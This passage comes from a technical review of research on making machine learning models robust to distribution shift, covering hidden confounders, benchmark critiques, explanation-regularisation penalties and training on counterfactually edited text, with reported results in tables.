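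The evidence that hidden confounding explains these results is indirect. Reddy and colleagues measured changes between domains in the features, in the outcome and in the link between them. Hidden confounding would produce all of these changes, but the link would also change if states had different rules about who may receive food stamps. The researchers asked GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders for each dataset. Its suggestions are plausible but don't show that those confounders affect the data.

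The team also derives a formula implying that, under hidden confounding, models should learn relationships specific to each domain. One step in the derivation is doubtful. It assumes that, when features cause the outcome, knowing the outcome never makes the features less informative about the domain, and knowing the features never makes the outcome more informative about the domain. These two changes are always equal, so both assumptions can hold only if both changes are zero. In the regression example with the noise levels above, knowing Y makes X less informative about the training domain, because Y already reveals the domain most of the time. The case for stand-ins doesn't depend on this formula.

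A stand-in for a confounder can make a model more or less robust, depending on whether it keeps the same relation to the confounder in a new domain. If the new domain recorded W on a different scale, for example, the predictions would go wrong again. The metal token in Zech and colleagues' radiographs was also a stand-in for a confounder, the hospital, but it did not help in Indiana.

Another approach is to model the confounder directly. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) trains a separate expert for each value of the hidden confounder and combines their predictions. Reddy and colleagues point out that this method requires every value the confounder takes in the new domain to have appeared in training.

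### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Ordinary training may also do well because the benchmarks contain no shifts that would hurt it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that do better in the training domains also tend to do better in new ones. If models were improving by exploiting shortcuts that fail in the new domains, the models that did better in training should do worse there.

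On the toy images, the colour rule is less accurate than the shape rule only when colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time. A benchmark with only milder shifts would always favour ordinary training, and wouldn't show what happens when colour becomes misleading. The paper argues that many popular benchmarks have this problem, and so don't test robustness to spurious correlations, although they are meant to.

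This criticism limits what the comparisons can prove, but it doesn't show that harmful shifts are common. If researchers keep only datasets on which the more accurate models do worse after the shift, ordinary training will look bad. They still have to show that those datasets resemble the conditions in which models are used. Nastl and Hardt chose tasks with naturally occurring domains, and argue that proponents of causal methods must now provide real datasets on which their methods succeed.

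Averages can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a new domain for examples on which the usual pattern reverses. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, despite high average performance there. That can happen if a model is slightly worse than other models on most patients and much better on the rest.

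OODSelect searches for examples where the better models fail, so finding some doesn't prove that a shortcut is responsible. The researchers report that the subsets are semantically coherent, meaning that their examples have something recognisable in common, which gives a developer a property to investigate. In the comparisons of feature sets, this means a model with all the features could perform better on average and still fail a large group of patients.

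*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) criticises DomainBed experiments for starting from networks already trained on labelled images and for testing on one domain at a time. It recommends using several test domains, and networks that either start from scratch or have been trained only on unlabelled data.

### Where causal knowledge has helped

Nastl and Hardt themselves name some promising cases for causal methods. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. Training data from hospital patients would include the effects of hospital treatment, which patients at home don't receive. Another is predicting deaths in a hospital that changes its computer system, which can alter how staff record information without altering anyone's health. In both medical cases, someone can describe in advance what will change and which features it will affect. Causal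 methods have also shown promise on photographs of wild animals and on images that contrast urban with non-urban scenes.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) gives more direct evidence. Its model, cDEEP, first infers which variables directly cause a patient's outcome and then uses only those. In one test, the researchers trained it on patients admitted before 2014 and evaluated it on later ones. The paper reports high accuracy under such shifts. But a version trained further on all the variables did better, and beat invariant risk minimisation, REx and Group DRO in most comparisons. The researchers suggest that the non-causal variables contain information that the causal ones don't fully capture. So causal knowledge may have been useful as a starting point for training, even though using only the causes did not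 give the best results.

Kostin and colleagues start from a list of feature sets that might be stable, such as the causes alone or the causes plus one symptom, so they don't have to decide in advance which set to use. They train a linear model on each set with plentiful data from the old domain, then use a small labelled sample from the new domain to choose among the models or combine them. They also compare these models with one trained only on the new sample, in case none of the old models transfers.

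The number of labelled examples this takes depends on how much the candidates differ. Let Δ be the gap in error between the best candidate and its closest rival in the new domain, and M the number of candidates. With enough data from the old domain and a limited change in the features' distribution, a sample of size n is sufficient when

$$n\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\log M}{\Delta}$$

Halving the gap therefore doubles the number of examples needed. Kostin and colleagues prove that with a much smaller sample, no algorithm can reliably match the better of two candidates, even with unlimited data from the old domain. In linear causal models, large shifts produce large gaps, so a few labelled patients from a new hospital are most informative when choosing the wrong features would do the most harm.

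## Training a model to match an approved explanation

Deleting a column from a table stops a model from relying on it, but a shortcut in an image or text is harder to delete. Explanation regularisation leaves the shortcut in the data and penalises the model during training when its attributions differ from those a person approves. This is the most literal way to turn an explanation into a more robust model, but it works only if a change in the attributions reflects a change in what the model relies on.

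### The penalty in the loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the gradient as the explanation. For each feature of each training example, they measure how steeply the model's output changes when that feature changes slightly. Training then minimises

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small parameters}}$$

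Here n runs over the training examples, d over the features and k over the classes. The label y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, ŷ is the predicted probability, and the θ's are the model's parameters. The first and last terms are standard. The middle term is large when the output is sensitive to features it shouldn't depend on.

A person has to supply A, a mask with a 1 for every feature that should be irrelevant to a given example and a 0 everywhere else. Not every example needs a mask. Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny artificial images that two different rules could classify, and made it switch from one rule to the other by providing masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some of those images. But whoever makes the masks must already know what the shortcut is and which pixels it occupies.

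The penalty applies only to irrelevant features. Requiring large gradients for relevant features would be a mistake, because when a model is correct and highly confident, a small change to any feature may barely affect its output.

The toy images show what the penalty weight does. Suppose the model's log-odds of "yes" are a·s + b·c, where s and c code shape and colour as +1 or −1. A simplified penalty, λb² added to the average loss, discourages reliance on colour. The best weights are then:

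| λ | Weight on shape (a) | Weight on colour (b) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if colour reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.77 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.14 | 75% | 75% |

The model's answers switch from following colour to following shape when λ rises above about 0.084. No finite penalty brings the weight on colour to exactly 0. At λ = 1, the model still gives a red circle a slightly higher probability of "yes" than a green one (0.77 against 0.71).

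Choosing the penalty weight λ by accuracy on held-out data, the usual method, would fail here because held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so developers would choose a λ that is too small. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equally large. In their test, missing the right value by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ reduced the model to guessing.

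### Results with planted shortcuts

The main experiment used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test images, while the same network scored 96% when trained and tested without squares. Adding a penalty for relying on the square's pixels brought the network's accuracy up to that of the one trained without squares.

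A second dataset combined measurements of flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Removing the four flower columns from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. Networks penalized for relying on those columns were almost as accurate without them as with them.

These results show that the method can work when the mask is exact, but not that it was needed, since the researchers could have deleted the four columns or covered the corners instead. Ross and colleagues argue that a soft penalty is safer than deletion because the people who draw masks make mistakes.

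They also tried training without masks. After training one network, they marked the features with the steepest slopes, trained a second network with a penalty on those features, and repeated the process. An expert would then choose among the resulting models. On the digits, the second network already regained the accuracy lost to the grey squares, but some later networks began to use the squares again. Because the procedure only produces alternatives, it would have steered the second network away from the right feature if the first had relied on it.

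A gradient also describes only small changes. An output can be flat around every training example and still respond strongly to a large change in the feature, as in the earlier example of a curve that levels off. A network could therefore reduce the penalty while still relying on the shortcut. For the digits, the test set ruled this out because its random grey squares changed the shortcut itself.

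### Better explanations from the same model

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for this kind of failure in text classifiers. Here the approved explanation is a rationale, the set of words in a text that justify its label. The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{explanation}}$$

where the second term measures how far the model's attributions are from the rationale. Earlier studies had found that this improves accuracy on unfamiliar texts, and had credited the improvement to greater reliance on the rationale words. They had mostly checked this with the same attribution method that they used in the penalty.

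Ferreira and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, using a standard dataset called SST-2 and an existing rule for deriving rationales. They repeated each training run with 15 random seeds and tested the classifiers on four other collections of reviews. They compared three methods for guiding the model:

- Top-layer attention is the weight that the last layer of the network gives to each word.
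- Attention rollout combines these weights across all layers.
- Input × gradient multiplies each input value by the slope of the output.

They then measured agreement with the rationales using these methods and others not used in training, including ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through all the layers. The agreement score is an AUC multiplied by 100, so 50 means that a method ranks rationale words no higher than other words. The table shows results for joint training, where the researchers chose λ by classification performance, and strict training, where they required the explanation loss to be close to its minimum.

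| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |

Guiding top-layer attention raised its agreement with the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6. ALTI's agreement rose by 5.5 points, and that of the other methods barely changed. A layer-by-layer analysis showed that only the top layer had changed. By that layer, the representation of each word already contains information from the words around it, so the top layer can put its attention weight on the approved words while the lower layers still use the others.

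Rollout is harder to satisfy in this way because it covers every layer. In joint training its agreement hardly changed. Under the strict requirement it rose to 89.1, and all the other methods rose with it, which suggests that these models really did rely more on the rationale words. But they also classified worse, as their F1 scores show (F1 is a measure of accuracy that here counts both classes equally):

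| Training | SST-2 | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, joint | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Attention, strict | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, strict | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

Strict guidance of input × gradient was worse still, and lowered the score on Movies to 75.8.

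The accuracy gains are small, and greater reliance on the approved words doesn't seem to cause them. Joint training with rollout gained 1.7 points on Movies while the explanations stayed almost the same. Strict guidance of attention produced better explanations than joint guidance, but without the accuracy gain. Across individual runs, Ferreira and colleagues found no correlation between a model's agreement with the rationales and its score on new kinds of reviews.

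Results did vary less between runs. On Movies, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 points without guidance to 2.4 with joint guidance of attention, mainly because fewer runs generalised badly. The additional loss may simply make training more stable, as other penalties can. Guiding attention towards randomly chosen words would test this, since a stabilising effect shouldn't depend on which words the penalty favours.

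The strict requirement is an extreme case, and a moderate amount of real change might still help. Ferreira and colleagues also used only one pretrained network and one task. Even so, anyone who reports that explanation regularisation changed what a model relies on now needs to show this with a method other than the one in the penalty, preferably by editing the text and rerunning the model.

### Penalties without masks

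Two newer methods for images have reported larger gains and don't require anyone to mark pixels. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two networks together. One predicts the label, such as a dog's breed, and the other predicts a known confounder, such as the background. Both produce heat maps with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions where a network's last convolutional layer contributes most to an answer. The loss includes a penalty for similarity between the two maps:

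$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{confounder}}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S(M_{\text{label}},M_{\text{confounder}})$$

where the M's are the heat maps and S measures how similar they are. If the second network looks at the beach to recognise a beach, the first has to look elsewhere to recognise the dog. The developer supplies a confounder label for every training image instead of a mask.

Medina and colleagues compared five versions of S with ordinary training and with Group DRO. They used ResNet-50, a standard pretrained image network, and three random seeds. Accuracy in the worst group was:

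| Dataset | Label and confounder | Ordinary training | Group DRO | eX2L (absolute difference) | eX2L (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digit, colour | 25.1% | 63.8% | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| Waterbirds | Bird, background | 23.7% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| CelebA | Hair colour, gender | 39.6% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Spawrious, easy | Breed, background | 84.1% | 90.3% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
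| Spawrious, hard | Breed, background | 54.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% | 64.3% |

The best result here for explanation regularisation is a gain of 12 points over Group DRO on the hard version of Spawrious, a set of AI-generated dog pictures. It varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The other three versions of S did slightly or much worse than Group DRO on the same data, and one averaged 38.0%. With ConvNeXt-Base, a newer and larger network, the advantage over Group DRO shrank to 2.8 points.

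Much of the improvement over ordinary training probably comes from balanced sampling, which shows the network the same number of images from each combination of label and confounder. Group DRO and eX2L used it here, but the ordinary baseline didn't. In preliminary runs on the coloured digits, the best-performing version of eX2L in the table scored 66.4% in the worst group with balanced sampling and 5.4% without it.

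The results on the coloured digits also cast some doubt on the explanation for the gains. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels in those images, so keeping the two heat maps apart can't separate the features, yet eX2L still beat Group DRO by almost 4 points. On Waterbirds, Medina and colleagues found that internal representations differed much less between images with land backgrounds and images with water backgrounds under eX2L than under the other methods. This is better evidence of reduced reliance than a changed heat map, though swapping the backgrounds behind the same birds would be a more direct test.

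Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, don't use confounder labels either. They blend two images of the same class from different domains and penalise the network if its explanation of the blend differs from a blend of its explanations of the two images. A further term favours explanations that highlight few features, because a map that gave every pixel equal credit would otherwise avoid the penalty.

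Average accuracy rose from 46.1% with ordinary training to 53.0% with this method on wildlife photographs from four camera locations, with each location held out in turn for testing. It rose from 77.5% to 79.5% on another set of photographs. Training on blended images can improve robustness by itself, so these comparisons don't show how much the explanations contributed. The method also can't detect a shortcut that works in all the training domains, because the explanations would already be consistent.

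### Penalties compared with other repairs

The study by Delzer and Bender, which an earlier section cited for its dependence on shortcut labels, is a harder test because it gives every method very little data. It includes RR-ClArC, a penalty on a direction inside the network instead of on pixels. Averaging over images with and without the shortcut gives a vector v that points from one kind to the other in the network's internal representation a. The penalty is

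$$\lambda\,\bigl(\nabla_a f\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

so training reduces the response of the output f to movement along v. A direction of this kind can represent a shortcut that has no fixed position in the image, such as a colour cast.

The researchers used nine versions of five image datasets. Eight versions had 800 training and 200 validation images each, and the shortcut was so strong that the smallest groups had 8 training and 2 validation images. The researchers trained a small network, ResNet-18, in the ordinary way, then applied each repair to the same trained network. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and shortcut. "Symmetric" means that the shortcut was a strong clue to both classes. CFKD is a method that adds edited images to the training data.

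| Dataset and shortcut | No repair | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares (asymmetric) | 68.1% | 77.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling (asymmetric) | 59.4% | 64.0% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
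| Blond hair (asymmetric) | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital colour (symmetric) | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumour tissue (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

RR-ClArC beat Group DRO on eight of the nine and averaged 78.9% accuracy over all nine, compared with 71.3% for Group DRO and 64.7% without repair. CFKD averaged 84.1%. This is fairly strong evidence that penalizing an explanation can reduce reliance on a known shortcut, because for most of the datasets accuracy was measured on large, separate test sets with many images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

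The results are a less dependable guide to choosing a method. RR-ClArC was very sensitive to its settings, and because the smallest groups had only two validation images each, choosing between settings was partly luck. When the shortcut labels came from an automated tool instead of the researchers, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, lower than the unrepaired model's.

The comparison also favours CFKD and handicaps the standard methods. A second network, trained on data without the shortcut, checked CFKD's edited images in place of a human expert. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that already fitted the training images almost perfectly. Bender is one of the inventors of CFKD.

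### Adversarial perturbations

If every entry of the mask A is 1, the penalty flattens the model's response to all features, and nobody has to decide which ones are irrelevant. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, uses this version as a defence against adversarial attacks. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To a first approximation, the log-odds z can then move by at most

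$$|\Delta z|\approx\varepsilon\sum_d\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}\right|$$

If an image has 10,000 pixels and the log-odds have a slope of 0.02 with respect to each one, changing every pixel by 0.01 can move the log-odds by 2, enough to lower a probability from 0.73 to 0.27. If the slopes were half as large, the same change would lower the probability only to 0.5.

Ross reports that networks trained with this penalty resisted attacks at least as well as networks given adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. This held whether or not the attacker could inspect the network. The accuracy tests used attacks that follow the network's gradient. The gradient can be small at the original image and large a short distance away, so resisting a single step along it is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting an attack that searches in many steps.

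The reverse also appears to hold, since networks trained to resist attacks tend to have gradient maps that look clearer to people. In an experiment by Ross, human subjects found the altered images that fooled the penalised networks easier to interpret. This is likely because faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels no longer affect the output much, so the remaining gradients follow visible shapes.

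A clear heat map can still highlight a shortcut, such as the metal token in a radiograph. The token is bright and well defined, so an attacker limited to faint changes couldn't add one. A network could therefore resist such attacks and produce clear heat maps while still diagnosing pneumonia from the token. Its resistance to attacks is little reason to expect accurate diagnoses at a new hospital.

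### Causal or observational guidance

None of these experiments uses the same repair method throughout and changes only whether the guiding explanation is causal or observational. The experiment by Ferreira and colleagues comes closest, because it applies the same kind of penalty to the same network with different attribution methods. Joint guidance with input × gradient, which is roughly interventional for small changes, left the score on Movies almost unchanged at 91.1, while joint guidance with attention raised it to 93.1. But attention weights aren't observational attributions, and neither kind of joint guidance clearly changed what the models relied on.

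In Delzer and Bender's study, RR-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal representation that correlates with the shortcut, while CFKD changes images until the network's answer changes. CFKD did better on average, but it also adds training images, so its advantage could come from the explanation, the repair, or both.

The toy images suggest that a proper comparison might find an observational penalty on colour still adjusting a model that has already stopped using colour. When a model follows shape and ignores colour, as the developer wants, interventional attribution gives colour 0 for a red circle. Observational attribution gives it 0.1 because red images usually contain circles, so the penalty would still apply.

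Rozenfeld's formula for linear models shows where the push would lead. With weights β for shape and γ for colour, and a correlation of 0.4 between them, the observational score for colour is

$$\phi_{\text{colour}}=\gamma c+0.2\,(\beta c-\gamma s)$$

Averaged over the training images, the square of this score is smallest when γ is about −0.21β. A strong penalty would therefore teach the model to treat red as weak evidence for "no". Shape would still decide every answer in this case, but if the correlation between shape and colour were 0.9, the weight on colour would be about −0.68β. An interventional penalty is smallest when γ is 0. Researchers could test how much this matters in practice by training the same network once with each penalty, on data with a planted shortcut, and then changing the shortcut in the test images.

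## Training on counterfactual examples

Another way to repair a model is to change its training data rather than add an explanation penalty to its training objective. If a person edits a text just enough to change its label, the edit shows which words the label depends on, and the unchanged words now appear under both labels. Training on both versions should therefore make the model rely less on shortcuts. CFKD, the most accurate repair in Delzer and Bender's comparison, does something similar with images, but most of the research concerns text.

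### What a classifier learns from an edited pair

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to edit texts so that their labels changed. One worker made a negative film review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raising the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

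Suppose a simple classifier adds up a weight for each word and turns the total z into a probability of "positive", σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let b be the combined weight of the words that both versions share, and let the edited words contribute −a in the negative version and +a in the positive one. A training step on this pair changes the weight of each shared word in proportion to

$$1-\sigma(b+a)-\sigma(b-a)$$

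This is 0 when b is 0 and otherwise has the opposite sign to b. Training on the pair therefore moves the combined weight of "sports", "movie" and the other shared words towards zero, while raising the weight of "wildest" and lowering that of "worst".

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) shows how training on counterfactual examples changed word weights in a real classifier. The word "free" had a weight of −1.41 because it appeared in many negative book reviews. After training on pairs such as a free book that sounded boring and one that sounded interesting, its weight was −0.92. The weight of "awesome" rose from 0.58 to 1.84.

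In the toy images, the equivalent edit changes the shape and the label but keeps the colour. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the originals and 10% of the edited copies, so it does not predict the label in the combined set. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time, so the best rule is to follow shape. This works only if the editor already knows that shape is the stable feature.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

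The workers edited 2,440 reviews from the film site IMDb, 1,707 of them for training, at about five minutes and $0.65 per review. Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on different mixtures. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier of word counts:

| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
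|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The SVM trained on 1,700 original reviews performed at about chance on the edited ones. The SVM trained only on edited reviews did badly on the originals, probably because some words that signaled one sentiment in the originals signaled the opposite in the edits. For example, when an editor makes a negative review of a horror film positive, the word "horror" stays, so it signals praise among the edited reviews. When the training data included both kinds of review, the word no longer predicted sentiment.

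The same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews, so some of the gain could come from learning how those workers edit. A version of BERT trained to tell edited reviews from originals was right 77% of the time. Text that those workers didn't edit is a better test. With 3,400 training reviews in each case, replacing half of the originals with edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of classifier and the three sources, the edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons.

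The second task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers edited the premise or the hypothesis in pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset. BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs scored 77.8% on ordinary test pairs and 44.6% on pairs with an edited premise. When trained on a set of the same size that included edited pairs, it scored 73.5% and 64.6% on the same two tests. The edits also removed much of a known shortcut, clues in the wording of the hypothesis. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 60.2% after training on ordinary pairs. After training on the mixture it scored 44.0%, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer.

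### When edits fail

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same sentence pairs and evaluated it on MNLI, whose premises come from ten other sources of text. RoBERTa did better when trained on the 8,300 pairs that included edits than on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than when trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. If editing a pair takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, as an earlier study had found, there is little reason to pay for edits rather than new pairs.

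The edits even strengthened one shortcut. In SNLI, hypotheses that contain a negation tend to be labelled "contradiction". On test pairs whose hypothesis ends with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true", the model trained with edits did worse than both models trained without them. Huang and colleagues also point out that edited copies repeat most of the original. The set with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

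Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the failure to what the editors leave unchanged. Suppose the premise is about two children eating pizza and the hypothesis is that two children are eating something. An editor could make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number word appears equally often under both labels, and the model learns to ignore it.

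The toy images would have the same problem if they had a second stable feature, such as an outline that matched the label 70% of the time everywhere. If editors swapped only the shapes, the outline would match the label in 70% of the originals and 30% of the copies, so it would look exactly as useless as colour. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that when the edits cover too small a part of the stable features, training on them can give worse results than training without edits.

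They tested this by sorting the SNLI edits into types and training RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 sentence pairs. Accuracy on each type of edit was:

| Training pairs | Inserted words | Swapped words | Negation | Changed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| Swapped words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
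| Swapped phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% | 71.3% |

Training on insertions improved the model's performance on insertions but made it much worse at negation. Training on swapped phrases, the broadest category, transferred best. When Joshi and He added types of edit one by one and kept the number of pairs fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose, which is good evidence that the variety of edits matters and not just their number.

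Collecting more edits from the same kind of workers didn't supply that variety. On MNLI, edits helped more than ordinary pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Edits raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered that of RoBERTa, the better pretrained model, from 73.8% to 70.0%. The negation shortcut got worse here too, because a hypothesis with a negation was even more likely to be a contradiction among the edited pairs than among the originals.

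All these results come from models released in 2018 and 2019. If the trend from BERT to RoBERTa continued, edits of this kind would not help current models much, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

### The noise test

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, looked for a reason why edits had helped with reviews, and found a way to test explanations. They start from a linear model in which a hidden factor influences two features, X₁ and X₂, but only X₁ influences the outcome. With perfect measurements, a regression puts all its weight on X₁. If the measurements of X₁ are noisy, X₂ becomes useful as a second clue to its true value. When every effect and every other variance is 1, and the measurement noise has variance n, the weights are

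$$\beta_1=\frac{3}{3+2n},\qquad \beta_2=\frac{n}{3+2n}$$

At n = 3, the two features get equal weight. Noise in X₂ moves weight back to X₁, provided X₁ is also noisy.

That suggests testing any explanation that highlights words by replacing those words in the training texts with random ones and training a new model. If the highlighted words are the causal ones, accuracy should fall everywhere, most of all in new domains. Replacing the remaining words instead should lower accuracy on texts similar to the training texts, but raise it, or at least lower it less, in new domains.

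The team compared the words that human editors had changed with words highlighted by attention or by gradients. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost or gained when they replaced all the words in question:

| Words replaced | SVM, film reviews | SVM, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by editors | −11.1 | −28.4 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All others | −9.8 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
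| Highlighted by attention | −4.2 | −4.0 | +2.9 | −14.8 |
| All others | −10.5 | −5.5 | −20.2 | −26.2 |
| Highlighted by gradients | −10.3 | −7.7 | −5.8 | −1.0 |
| All others | −8.7 | −1.3 | −34.3 | −30.6 |

For the SVM, the results for the editors' words match the predictions. For BERT, only the weaker prediction holds, because replacing the other words reduced accuracy on Yelp by less than replacing the editors' words did, but still by a lot. Replacing only a tenth of the other words raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp by 1.7 points. But replacing a tenth of the words highlighted by gradients raised it by 4.6 points, so a little noise may help BERT whichever words are replaced.

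Attention failed the test, because replacing the words it highlighted hurt both models' performance less than replacing the rest. Gradients failed for BERT and came closer to passing for the SVM. The comparison is rough, because the sets of words differ in size and replacing a larger set destroys more of the text.

This test measures whether the highlighted words are stable causes of the label, so an attribution method can pass only if the model it explains already relies on the right words. An attribution can therefore fail the test and still be correct about the model. If a classifier relies on "horror", a correct attribution highlights "horror", and replacing that word should make the next model more robust.

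Kaushik and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the new domain. If a link between genre and opinion in book reviews also holds for audiobooks, noise in the genre words may not help there.

### Edits guided by a causal graph

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) changes the shortcut and keeps the label, the reverse of the edits described so far. Its main case is clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style becomes a clue to the diagnosis that fails at another hospital. In the paper's causal graph, the condition determines the note's medical content, the content and the caregiver determine the note's wording, and the caregiver correlates with the condition.

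The ideal training set would contain each patient's note as every caregiver would have written it. With N patients, K caregivers and a loss ℓ, the model h would minimise

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\bigl(h(\hat x_i(c)),\,y_i\bigr)$$

where x̂ᵢ(c) is an estimate of patient i's note in the style of caregiver c, and yᵢ is the diagnosis. The estimate is the hard part. Suppose one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A program that imitates her notes might invent high readings for other patients and mistake them for style.

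Feder and colleagues reduce this risk by using medications, laboratory results and vital signs to find a similar patient j, whose earlier note came from the same caregiver as patient i's but whose discharge summary came from caregiver c. They then estimate

$$\hat x_i(c)=x_i^{\text{earlier}}+\bigl(x_j-x_j^{\text{earlier}}\bigr)$$

In this version, each x is a numerical representation of a note, so no one writes new text. The method assumes that the records include everything that affects both the choice of caregiver and the note, and that changing the caregiver has the same effect on similar patients.

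The training notes came from a Boston hospital and the test notes from other institutions. In identifying medical conditions, the method raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 over ordinary training, and it clearly beat invariant risk minimisation and Group DRO. In finding leftover demographic details in anonymised notes, it raised the F1 score from 66.9 to 71.9. The score was 70.0 when rare combinations of caregiver and label were given more weight, and only 66.5 when the added examples came from a language model without guidance from the graph.

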